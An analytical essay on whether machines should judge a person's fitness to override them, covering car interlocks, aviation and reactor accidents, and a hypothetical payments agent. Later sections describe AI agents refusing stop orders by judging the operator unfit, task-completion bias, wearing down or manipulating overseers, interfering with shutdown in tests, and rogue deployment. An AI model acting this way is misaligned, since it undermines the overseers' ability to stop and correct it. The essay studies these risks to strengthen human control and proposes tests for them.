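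An average error rate doesn't show how errors differ between groups, and NHTSA's report discusses false positives as a single national total. A regulator would need error rates for each group and a way for people to correct a wrong test result, such as a doctor's certificate that switches the car to a different kind of test.

### Responses short of refusal

When a machine detects that someone may be unfit, it has options besides allowing or refusing control. NHTSA's 2023 report lists warnings, reduced speed, stopping in the lane or on the shoulder, and ignition or transmission locks as possible responses.

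A second test is often the cheapest way to reduce false refusals. If the two tests made independent mistakes, a second 99.9% accurate test would cut the 227 million false refusals to about 227,000. But the mistakes wouldn't be independent, because whatever caused the first test's mistake may also affect the second. If one in ten of the wrongly refused drivers failed again, there would still be about 23 million false refusals, though about 85% of all refusals would be correct. A different kind of test helps more than a repeat, so a breath sensor is a better check on a camera than another camera.

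Waiting helps a driver who has just woken up but does little for a drunk driver. Alcohol from mouthwash leaves the mouth within about 15 minutes, so a short wait can clear up a false alarm it caused. But blood alcohol falls by only about 0.015 percentage points an hour, so a driver at 0.16% would need more than five hours to get down to 0.08%.

Limiting speed is useful when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose refusal costs a sober driver $300 because there are no taxis, and that a low speed limit would cost him $20 in lost time but reduce the expected harm from a drunk driver from $1,300 to $300. At the 36% probability that follows a positive result, the expected costs are:

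- $468 for letting the person drive normally
- $192 for refusing
- $121 for letting the person drive slowly

With these numbers, the speed limit is the best choice whenever *p* is between about 2% and 48%. If the car could only yield or refuse, it would have to refuse whenever *p* was above 19%. The figures for harm are guesses. A slow car is also dangerous on a motorway, so a speed limit is better suited to town streets and the start of a trip.

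The car could also call a remote operator, who might notice that the driver is slurring, or that a driver who seems drunk has a facial palsy and is lucid. The payments agent could hold the transfer and call a colleague. Either call would pass the decision to a person who is probably fit, but it would take minutes, and with hundreds of millions of refusals a year the staff would have to work fast and would make errors of their own.

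Most of these options are easiest to use before the vehicle moves. NHTSA says that preventing or limiting motion would probably work well if a sensor detects alcohol at the start of a trip. The agency finds choosing a response harder once the vehicle is moving, and warns that stopping in a traffic lane could have "significant unintended consequences".

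## When stopping is not safe: accidents and design rules in aircraft and reactors

Stopping a car usually leaves everyone somewhere fairly safe, but stopping what an aircraft or a nuclear reactor is doing can itself be dangerous. An airliner has nowhere to stop in the air, so a pilot who switches off an automatic system has to take over its work by hand. Reactor operators can halt the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat and can melt if someone also stops the cooling.

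Aircraft and reactors are hard cases for the rule that anyone may stop a system but only a fit person may steer it. In some accidents the machine counteracted people who were right, and in others people overrode protections that should have been left in place.

### Pilots who were right

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted further forward. According to the American aviation regulator's summary of the redesign (FAA, 2020), these engines made the control column feel too light when the aircraft was close to a stall. A stall happens when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift. Boeing corrected the feel with software called MCAS. When a single sensor indicated that the angle of attack was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down.

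On 29 October 2018, Lion Air 610 left Jakarta with a left-hand sensor that read 21 degrees too high. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, records that MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes, and each time the pilots used their electric trim switches to raise it again. The switches interrupted MCAS but also reset it, so it could start again five seconds after a pilot let go. The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the nose-down trim built up until he was pulling on the column with a force of up to 46 kg and still losing height. The recording ends a minute after the handover, and all 189 people on board died.

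The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew landed safely. They used two cut-out switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor and trimmed by hand. They had discussed the aircraft's recent problems with an engineer before take-off, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them. Neither crew had any information about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the manuals.

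So the accident crew had a working override, but they had to recognise the problem before they would think of using it. Perez argues for stop buttons because a person can press one without knowing what has gone wrong, an advantage the cut-out switches lacked. Boeing had also assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would respond to a fault within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

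Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The crew used the cut-out switches, but they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel, probably because the aircraft was flying so fast. The electric trim was working again when MCAS commanded the final dive.

In October 2008, the pilot of Qantas 72 lost control of the aircraft's nose for only about two seconds. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was at 37,000 feet and had three units that measured angle of attack and other flight data. *In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) traces the fault to one unit, which began to send false spikes of about 50 degrees. The flight computers normally averaged the first two units' readings. If either reading jumped away from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next reading without comparing it with the rest. A second spike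 arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, so the computers accepted it.

The computers treated the spike as an approaching stall and pitched the aircraft down. The captain immediately pulled back on his stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. The dive threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling, and at least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. The captain then flew by hand to the nearest suitable airfield.

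The aircraft had plenty of height to lose. Below 500 feet, the protection acts only after the angle has been too high for two seconds, so a brief spike near the ground would have had no effect. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused anything worse.

In September 1993, the control system of Lufthansa 2904, an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw, blocked its pilot's attempt to brake. The crew had been warned of sudden wind changes and approached faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed, according to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*. The aircraft came down so lightly on the flooded runway that its right wheels touched nine seconds before its left ones, and it covered 755 metres in that time. The pilot tried the brakes straight after the first contact, found that they didn't work and asked his colleague for help.

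The aircraft's software locked out reverse thrust and the spoilers (wing panels that help press a landed aircraft onto its wheels) until it detected a landing. According to the University of Bielefeld, this required either both main wheels on the ground, or one on the ground and spinning at the equivalent of at least 72 knots. The brakes also needed spinning wheels. The tyres skimmed over water on the runway and didn't spin fast enough. Saarland University's *The Software Horror Picture Show* records that the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

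The lock was there because reverse thrust in flight can destroy an aircraft. In 1991 it destroyed a Lauda Air Boeing 767 and killed 223 people. The designers had provided two ways to detect a landing, but both depended on the wheels pressing firmly on the runway, so the water on it made both fail. A strong tailwind and other factors also contributed to the accident. A later analysis by Höhl and Ladkin at the University of Bielefeld identified fundamental causes that the official report mentioned but did not list as causes.

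### People who defeated a protection that was right

Colgan Air 3407, a turboprop airliner, was approaching Buffalo, New York, in February 2009 when its speed fell too low. A stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn the pilots to lower the nose and add power. The captain pulled back instead. A stick pusher then forced the column forward to prevent a stall, and he pulled against that too. According to the FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, he put the aircraft into a stall from which it couldn't recover. All 49 people on board died, as did one person on the ground.

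The shaker had activated early because the crew had left a switch in its setting for icy conditions, which raises the speed at which the warning starts. The aircraft therefore wasn't yet stalling, and the captain could have recovered. The NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022) attribute his response to startle and confusion, and add that he didn't recognise the pusher's movement as a proper step in recovering from a stall.

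At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The pressure fell, which automatically started emergency pumps that injected about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. They had been trained to keep the system from filling completely with water, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

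Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

The water gauge was probably correct, according to Physics Today. But the operators could also see that pressure was falling while the temperature stayed constant, and they should have concluded from this that the reactor was losing coolant. They took more than four hours to realise their mistake. The Kemeny Commission agreed that they had made a serious error but did not consider it the fundamental cause, because so much about the plant and their preparation had confused them.

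### Would a fitness check have helped?

A breath test or a camera would probably have passed nearly all of these people.

| Accident | What is known about the people | Evidence that could have shown who was right |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | Valid licences and medical certificates; the first officer had a record of poor handling | The other angle-of-attack sensor |
| Qantas 72 | Investigators judged the crew's responses timely and appropriate | The two units that still worked |
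| Lufthansa 2904 | The crew followed the manual on approach speed | A sign of landing that didn't depend on the wheels |
| Colgan 3407 | Licensed crew; the captain had a weak record | Airspeed |
| Three Mile Island | Licensed operators with above-average results | Falling pressure at a constant temperature |

Colgan is the least clear case. AVweb's *NTSB Blames Captain For Colgan Crash* reports that the investigators' board split over whether fatigue had contributed, and that the members who thought its effect was unproven prevailed. The captain had struggled in proficiency checks for almost two decades, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Probe blames pilot errors for Colgan Air's Buffalo crash*, and the airline had no formal programme for weak pilots. A better programme, which would have been a kind of fitness check that people carry out months ahead, might have retrained him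 or kept him off the flight.

Good certification does not guarantee competence in an emergency either. According to BTW Media, the Three Mile Island operators did better than the national average in licensing, but neither the licensing process nor their training had prepared them for the accident.

A factory robot's enabling switch stops the arm when a frightened technician clenches it. Software could not have reliably recognised the Colgan captain's confusion from his behaviour, because the Lion Air pilots also pulled back hard against a system that was pushing the nose down, and they were right to. Only the angle of attack distinguishes the two cases. A designer who wanted to prevent both accidents would do better to spend money on a second sensor to monitor the aircraft than on any sensor to monitor the pilot.

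Mistakes in either direction can also kill everyone on board. The two harms, *C* and *L*, are then about equal, so neither mistake is safer than the other, and the rule that refuses control above *C*/(*C* + *L*) has a threshold of about 50%.

None of this shows how often each kind of mistake happens, because investigators report on flights that went wrong. When a protection keeps a pilot from stalling, there is usually nothing to investigate. According to the ATSB, the Qantas accident was the only known case of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. To judge whether the protection was worth having, a designer would also need to know how many stalls it prevented in those hours, and nobody seems to have counted them.

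The same human error does not always cause an accident that people remember. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The operators there also interrupted the emergency injection, but they later closed a second valve to stop the leak, and the core was undamaged.

### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing disagree about how far software should be able to restrain a pilot. In an Airbus with electronic flight controls, the pilot normally cannot exceed the limits set by the computers. Pulling the stick all the way back, for example, produces only the steepest angle they allow. In Boeing's electronically controlled airliners, such as the 777, the controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it.

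Colgan 3407, which was neither a Boeing nor an Airbus, had a soft limit in this sense, and the captain overpowered it. A hard limit would probably have kept the wings from stalling however hard he pulled. On Qantas 72, the hard limit acted on false data, and the captain couldn't override it by pulling harder.

Airbus lets the limits lapse when the computers detect certain faults. On the A330, the protection against steep angles works only in the normal control mode, and the aircraft leaves that mode if, for example, the angle the computers are using goes above 30 degrees. This gives control back to the pilots when the data looks unreliable, but it leaves them without protection when their instruments may be misleading them too. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France 447, an A330 over the Atlantic. The limits lapsed, one of the pilots kept pulling the nose up until the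 aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

Boeing's softer approach, which was meant to give pilots the last word, did not prevent the MAX crashes. Boeing had added MCAS to meet a rule about how heavy the controls should feel, not to limit what the pilot could do. But MCAS moved the whole stabiliser, while the pilot's column moves only the elevator, a smaller hinged surface behind it. After several uncorrected MCAS commands, the elevator could no longer overcome the stabiliser, even if the pilots pulled back fully on the column. Boeing apparently had not intended this.

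The redesign that the FAA approved in November 2020 restored that ability. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle rises too high, and a pilot's use of the trim switches no longer resets it. It must also stop moving the stabiliser while the pilot can still control the aircraft with the column alone. Boeing added a monitor that stops false stabiliser commands from the flight computers, because the regulator no longer accepted a design whose safety depended on how quickly the crew carried out a checklist.

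These accidents don't show whether hard or soft limits are safer overall. Comparing the two manufacturers' accident rates wouldn't show this either, because their aircraft also differ in age, routes and crew training.

### Taking over, with a way to cancel

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Auto-GCAS, the US Air Force's ground-collision avoidance system, compares the aircraft's GPS position and predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

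*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated summary from the Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 F-16s since September 2014. An older count in Defence Blog was 10 pilots and nine aircraft. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions, which account for three quarters of F-16 deaths. The laboratory helped to develop the system, and a count of saves leaves out any needless interventions, but it is hard to explain how an aircraft could recover with its pilot unconscious unless the system had intervened. *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a pilot from an allied country who passed out during a training manoeuvre and later met the team that had tested the software.

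The system has no sensor for the pilot's condition. It waits until the last instant to intervene, by which time an alert pilot would nearly always have pulled up. The pilot's response to a particular danger thus serves as a check on his fitness. A fit pilot has little reason to resent the system, because it rarely intervenes while he is still in control.

The pilot can also cancel the recovery. He may need to if, for example, the map is wrong or pulling up would send him into another aircraft. If he is unconscious, he can't cancel it, and the recovery continues as the designers intended. But a disoriented pilot could cancel a recovery that he needs. The Colgan captain fought hard against a correct protection, and he might well have pressed a cancel button if he had had one.

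Light aircraft now have a similar but slower system, Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which can fly to a runway and land if the pilot seems to be incapacitated. In its first use in a real emergency, it engaged by itself over Colorado after the cabin lost pressure. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) reports that the two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were fully conscious. They let the system continue because of the mountains, cloud and ice, and it landed near Denver. It had in effect wrongly treated two fit pilots as incapacitated, but the mistake did no harm because they were free to take back control and preferred its help.

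### Letting a protective action finish

American reactor designers follow a stricter rule. IEEE 603, an engineering standard for nuclear safety systems, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has begun, whether a sensor or a person started it. Returning the equipment to normal then takes a separate, deliberate act. NRC (1997), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper, proposed making the 1991 edition compulsory for changes to protection systems at existing plants. The final rule, in 1999, applied it to new plants and gave existing ones more choice.

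A reactor's emergency shutdown is the simplest example. The control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds, and an operator who changes their mind can't halt the rods partway. Allowing that would gain little, because an unnecessary shutdown costs the company only some electricity sales.

The rule restricts only cancelling a shutdown. Operators can always start one by hand, as they did at the Salem plant in New Jersey on 22 and 25 February 1983. Both times, the automatic system signalled for the reactor to shut down, but worn parts kept both of the necessary circuit breakers from opening. NRC's *Issue 75* records that the manual shutdown worked each time. If only the automatic system had been able to start a shutdown, the worn parts could have caused a serious accident.

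The completion rule protects emergency cooling less than it seems to, because the action may count as complete once the pumps are running and the valves are in position. After that, the standard allows operators to intervene deliberately. An earlier standard, IEEE 279, already had a similar rule before the accident at Three Mile Island, so such a rule wouldn't by itself have kept the operators from throttling the pumps.

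After the accident, the NRC told operators of similar plants to keep the emergency injection running, generally until the coolant was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. This rule addresses the mistake much more directly. Operators may still reduce the flow, but only once the reactor's temperature and pressure show that it is safe, and the condition is the same however skilled or tired they are.

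The reactor rules also suggest that the idea that anyone may stop the system could be repaired by defining "stop" as bringing the plant to its safe state. The operators at Three Mile Island who cut back the emergency cooling pumps were literally stopping a machine, but under this definition the emergency cooling was the stop, and they overrode it. A designer could then let anyone in the control room trigger a stop and still make it hard to cancel.

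### What the accepted refusals have in common

Regulators and pilots have tolerated some machines that overrule people but not others. The original MCAS is a useful comparison because authorities grounded the aircraft and let it return only after changes to several MCAS features.

| | MCAS in 2018 | MCAS since 2020 | Auto-GCAS | Reactor shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it may do | Push the nose down | Push the nose down | Roll upright and pull up | Insert the control rods |
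| For how long | Repeatedly, while the sensor reads high | Once each time the angle rises too high | Seconds | Seconds |
| What it relies on | One sensor | Two sensors that must agree | GPS and a terrain map | Usually several separate sensors |
| Where it ends | No safe limit on repeated commands | The pilot keeps enough control of pitch | Flying away from the ground | Chain reaction stopped, cooling still needed |
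| Who approved it | FAA | FAA, with other countries' authorities involved | US Air Force | NRC |

The accepted systems each do one narrow thing briefly and leave the machine in a condition the designers chose in advance. Most rely on evidence from more than one source, and someone other than the manufacturer has examined the design. A car that ignores a driver's attempt to steer into a van alongside would also fit this description.

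Auto-GCAS doesn't match it perfectly. Its map has no independent backup comparable to a second angle-of-attack sensor, and the Air Force both sponsored and approved the system. The cancel button partly makes up for the missing backup, because it lets a pilot who can see the ground overrule the system. Outside approval isn't enough on its own. The FAA certified the original MCAS, and KNKT later judged both the design and the certification inadequate.

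The drunk man's locked steering wheel meets these standards fairly well. It blocks only steering, the journey ends at his house or at the roadside, and a regulator could approve it before the car goes on sale. But it would stay locked for half an hour or more, far longer than anything in the table, giving the car many more chances to meet something its sensors miss. It would also often depend on a single alcohol sensor. Designers could require a second kind of evidence before the wheel locks, and release it if the car's diagnostics begin to conflict, much as Airbus does with its limits.

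If the operator says stop while a transfer is already under way, the payments agent can apply the completion rule and finish that one transfer. The bank's records would show whether it halted straight afterwards. The rule would not cover sending the other 199 payments because the operator seems tired, since the agent would be relying on its own reading of her and would stop only after sending every payment she had told it not to send.

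## Whether an AI can be trusted to judge who is fit

An AI agent that decided its operator was too tired to stop it would be judging an attempt to interrupt its own work. It could therefore have a stake in the result, unlike an ignition interlock testing a driver.

A simple device can be biased too, but only if people make it so. Perez gives the example of Volkswagen, whose staff programmed its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. Prosecutors could charge the people responsible. If an agent learned during training to find reasons for carrying on, there might be no programmed instruction to discover and nobody who intended the bias.

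The conflict of interest matters most when the operator wants the agent to stop. If the payments agent wrongly refuses to send money to a new account, the money stays where it is until somebody corrects the mistake, but if it wrongly refuses to stop, it keeps sending payments while the operator argues with it.

### Four ways the judgement can fail

The agent may be mistaken about whether the operator is fit. It can't see her, so it has to rely on how she types, when she types and what she orders. Her typing errors may come from exhaustion, from dyslexia or from hurrying because she has noticed money going to the wrong place. An order that contradicts an earlier one may show that she is confused or that she has learned something new. Often the agent will never find out which explanation was right.

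An AI's judgement may also lean towards finishing the task. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes. They told the models that the user would donate to a good cause or a bad one, depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. In one run, the good cause would get the money only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. Its estimate went from 54 million to 48 million, then to 41 million, and it finally answered 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimates as honest.

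The example is uncomfortable because each of those revisions was defensible. Nobody knows exactly how many spots a giraffe has or how tired an operator is, so an agent could reach a convenient answer to either question through a series of reasonable steps. In an exploratory experiment closer to the payments case, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

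The biases they measured were often small, and they didn't test high-stakes tasks in the real world. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested models from seven companies as judges of other models' answers and found no significant bias towards the judges' own makers. Bias seems to depend on the model and the question, so finding little bias on one kind of question is weak evidence about another.

An agent that works with the operator all night can also partly control how tired and confused she appears, and so affect the evidence it uses to judge her fitness. It might send her forty requests for approval after midnight, ask her to justify the stop in detail and then count her muddled answers against her. The agent doesn't have to plan this, since training that rewards finished batches could reinforce habits that happen to wear people down. Carey and Everitt's account of human control rules out inappropriate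 influence over the overseer, but such influence can be hard to identify because a manipulative question can look exactly like a necessary one.

Finally, an outsider could persuade the agent that the rightful operator is unfit. Suppose the fraudster who emailed the new account number also writes to the agent as the finance director, warning truthfully that the operator has been awake for two days and telling it to ignore her until morning. The fraudster only has to raise enough doubt about her condition and doesn't need her password. Each frantic attempt she makes to stop the payments will seem to confirm the warning. An exception for unfit operators gives attackers a new way to lock out operators who are fit. Software can also do the impersonating. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports on agents that posed as a website's administrator.

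### How far anyone can rule this out

Models have at times interfered with shutdown in controlled tests. It is harder to establish whether they would do so in ordinary use, by misjudging an operator or in some other way.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examines whether its models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. But it acknowledges that such cases may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognise that they are being tested more often than it believes.

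Both concessions are relevant to fitness judgements. An agent could behave well in thousands of ordinary conversations and discount an operator's judgement only when she is exhausted, alone and about to halt a nearly finished job, a situation that few general tests would include.

In October, the evaluation group METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

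Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though they state that it redacted nothing. They also looked at catastrophes, which are very different from a batch of payments that runs ten minutes too long. Limited capability offers the payments firm little reassurance, because an agent doesn't need to be very capable to ignore a tired woman's order. METR's progress report for June 2026 had already found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they run without their developers' permission.

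### Checks on users in chat assistants

No widely used AI system is known to test whether people are fit to override it. The closest equivalents are chat assistants' checks on a user's age and state of mind.

OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the times of day when the person uses it. If the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the stricter settings for teenagers. An adult wrongly classed as under 18 can regain full access by sending a selfie to an outside company that verifies ages. OpenAI gave no error rate at launch, but The Wall Street Journal later reported that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults.

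The route of appeal is the most useful part to copy, because it relies on a different kind of evidence and a different organisation. But it works partly because age is easy to document, and an operator whom an agent suspects of exhaustion has no similar document to prove she is alert.

Distress is harder to detect than age. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Clinicians who assessed the model's replies to conversations about mental health agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the experts who would have to evaluate such a system often disagree about what it should have done.

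OpenAI published no error rates for its detector, but true cases, like drunk trips, are rare. If a detector caught 90% of the users at risk and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, only about 12% of its warnings would be correct.

A false alarm rate like that is tolerable because the usual response is mild. A person who didn't need a crisis line's number can ignore it. When the system suspects that a teenager with a linked parental account is in acute distress, trained staff review the case before OpenAI alerts the parents. Neither check prevents the user from stopping the assistant, and an adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a child can still close the conversation.

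### Putting the check somewhere else

A firm that distrusts its agent's judgement can still protect itself against exhausted staff. Perez recommends both outside controls for stopping an agent and permissions that limit in advance what it can do. Setting limits in advance also works for fitness checks.

An independent device could be as simple as a clock. The firm's payment software might record when the operator last had eight hours off and block new payees once she has been working for sixteen hours. Hours awake are a reasonable measure, since Dawson and Reid found in 1997 that after 24 hours without sleep, people did about as badly on a hand-eye coordination task as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.10%.

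The clock records when she logged in but not whether she slept beforehand, and it would block someone who copes well with long shifts. A short reaction test would come closer to measuring her ability, though it could raise many false alarms, as the Quick Key did in cars. But neither device is designed to get the batch finished, and nothing in her conversation with the agent can change the result. The block has to be in the payment software or at the bank, where the agent has no password to remove it. Her order to stop shouldn't have to pass through the block.

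The firm could instead require a second person to approve the new account. Suppose an exhausted operator would accept a fraudulent account 30% of the time and a rested colleague 5% of the time. If they judge separately, both will accept it 1.5% of the time. But if the colleague follows the operator's decision half the time without checking, both will accept it about 16% of the time.

That makes the colleague's independence worth protecting. He should phone the supplier on a number the firm already has, and the agent should not choose who approves the request or write the only summary he reads. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model pressured a real developer to approve its code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If no colleague is awake, the new payments wait until morning, which will annoy some suppliers.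 The operator can still stop the batch by herself.

A third option is to check only who she is and what her job allows. The firm might let her send up to £5,000 a day to accounts it hasn't used before. If the remaining 200 payments come to £80,000, her order to redirect them would fail whether she was exhausted or well rested, so nobody would have to collect evidence about her sleep. A fraudster could take at most £5,000 that night. The limit doesn't prevent mistakes within it, such as paying a regular supplier twice, so it suits firms whose ordinary mistakes are easy to reverse.

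### Instructions given while fit

All three options impose a rule on the operator, but she could also impose one on herself. Philosophers and doctors call an instruction to disregard one's own later orders a Ulysses contract. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens and tells them to ignore any order to release him while the singing lasts.

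Psychiatry has tried this with people through advance directives, which patients write while well to tell staff how to treat them in a future crisis. Some directives also ask staff to override the patient's refusals during the crisis. Gergel and colleagues (2021) asked 565 people with bipolar disorder in Britain about these self-binding directives, and 82% were in favour. Most supporters said they favoured them because illness distorts their thinking.

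The evidence on outcomes is mixed. In a French trial with 394 patients (Tinland and colleagues, 2022), hospitals compulsorily admitted 27% of those who were offered help from someone with experience of mental illness in writing a directive, compared with 40% of the others. A trial in England with 569 patients (Thornicroft and colleagues, 2013) found that a similar plan, which patients agreed with staff, had no clear effect on compulsory admissions. The directives in these trials mostly recorded preferences, so the trials are weaker evidence about contracts that bind a person against their will.

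People also rarely write directives without help. Swanson and colleagues (2006) found that 61% of patients completed one after a session with a trained helper, compared with 3% of those given only general information. A firm that wants its staff to use such instructions would do well to ask for them when it sets up the agent.

On a quiet morning, the operator might tell the payment software to accept no new payees from her between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The condition must be one that a clock or another outside source can settle, because a condition like "when I'm exhausted" would require the software to judge whether she is exhausted. She should be able to cancel the instruction, but only with a day's delay, so that she can't cancel it just when it is meant to restrain her. The drunk man could do much the same by locking his steering wheel before he leaves for the bar.

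An instruction to ignore stops is a harder case. She may know that she panics at night and halts batches for no reason, and ask the agent to ignore her when she does. The agent would then be refusing on her authority, which deserves more respect than a refusal it came up with itself. But she can't know in the morning what she will notice by midnight. It would be safer to let the stop take effect at once and keep her from deleting the unfinished batch until the next day. She could then easily resume the batch after a needless panic, and a justified stop would still have worked.

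### Records that somebody reads

UN Regulation 157 requires an automated car to record the date and time of each occasion on which it weakens or suppresses a driver's input, along with events such as handover requests and detected collisions. After a crash, an investigator can therefore find out that the driver tried to steer and that the car resisted. The entry alone doesn't show whether the car should have resisted, but without it the manufacturer could blame the driver for doing nothing.

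The payments agent should leave a similar record whenever it refuses, delays or questions an order. The record would need to include the operator's exact words, the rule the agent applied and the evidence it used, and be kept in a file the agent can't edit. A reviewer should also check a sample of the orders the agent obeyed, since reviewing only the refusals can't show how often it obeyed an unfit person.

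Large logs are hard to search, however. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases, but it missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and those contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

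Nobody could read 9.2 million transcripts by hand, so having a model review them was probably unavoidable, but it meant that Claude was helping to decide whether Claude had misbehaved. A firm with a few hundred doubtful orders a month can have a person read them. That review can show the firm whether its agent questions orders to stop far more often than orders to continue, though it won't recover money that has already gone to a fraudster.

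### When the operator is the danger

A serious reply from people who want machines to judge their overseers is that a system that reliably obeys will also obey a drunk, a blackmailed employee or a thief. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the same problem in politics. People who try to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them refuse. An AI workforce that never refused would remove this obstacle. Similarly, an operator who wanted to steal £80,000 would no longer need a clerk's cooperation.

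But much of this danger comes from what a system can be told to do, and comparatively little from its willingness to stop. An agent can refuse to send money to a thief and still halt as soon as the thief tells it to. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude draws roughly this distinction. The model may decline a task but should not undermine legitimate efforts to stop or correct it. Refusing to act leaves the system idle, which supporters of human control would also want if the system were wrong.

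The distinction doesn't hold when the machine's job is to guard something. A thief might order a fraud-detection agent to shut down before moving the money. As with reactor cooling, designers can define the safe state so that switching off the agent also freezes outgoing payments. A malicious operator could also try to rewrite the agent's instructions so that it stops refusing. The firm therefore needs two people to approve any change to those instructions, for the same reason it needs two to approve a new account.

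A well-informed agent might often judge better than these fixed rules, but knowing more than others doesn't make someone their boss, as the philosopher David Estlund has pointed out. Rost (2026) draws on this point in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, which considers much more powerful systems that might govern people. Rost argues that the power to override such a system must belong to identifiable human institutions, and that using it must not require abilities they lack. By that standard, an operator should never have to win an argument with her agent about her own fitness to make it stop, since she might lose even when she is well rested.

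### How to test a fitness judgement

A firm could test its agent's judgements of fitness before letting it act on them. The agent would record whether it thought the operator was fit, then obey her either way. Volunteers could also do the same payment work once after a full night's sleep and once after a night without any. Researchers would count the planted frauds and errors each person caught in each session, then compare the results with the agent's verdicts. They would need to measure the agent's error rate separately for people who type slowly, have dyslexia or write in a second language.

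Accuracy doesn't guarantee impartiality. Researchers can test for impartiality by adapting the method Betley and colleagues used on the giraffe question, where they changed only the detail that gave the model a reason to prefer one answer.

| What differs between two copies of a conversation | What would suggest a problem |
|---|---|
| The batch is 10% or 95% finished | More verdicts of "unfit" when it is nearly finished |
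| The operator asks the agent to stop, or to work faster, with equally good reasons | More verdicts of "unfit" when she asks it to stop |
| The agent judges its own operator, or the operator of an unrelated system | Harsher verdicts on its own operator |
| A warning about her condition comes from a verified colleague or an unknown sender | The same trust in both warnings |

Suppose the agent judges the operator unfit in 12% of 1,000 conversations when she asks it to work faster, and in 19% of the matching copies when she asks it to stop. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, researchers can randomly swap the "faster" and "stop" labels between matching copies thousands of times and count how often a gap that large appears. In this example, it almost never would. *Corporate Loyalty* used 100,000 such shuffles for its own comparisons.

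Finding no gap would be encouraging but not conclusive. Betley and colleagues point out that a model may show no bias simply because it has no preference about the difference being tested. The wording of the instructions matters too. When they asked coding agents to grade other models' answers fairly, the bias disappeared in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. The firm would have to test the agent with the exact instructions it planned to use, and mix the test cases with ordinary work so that the agent was less likely to recognise them.

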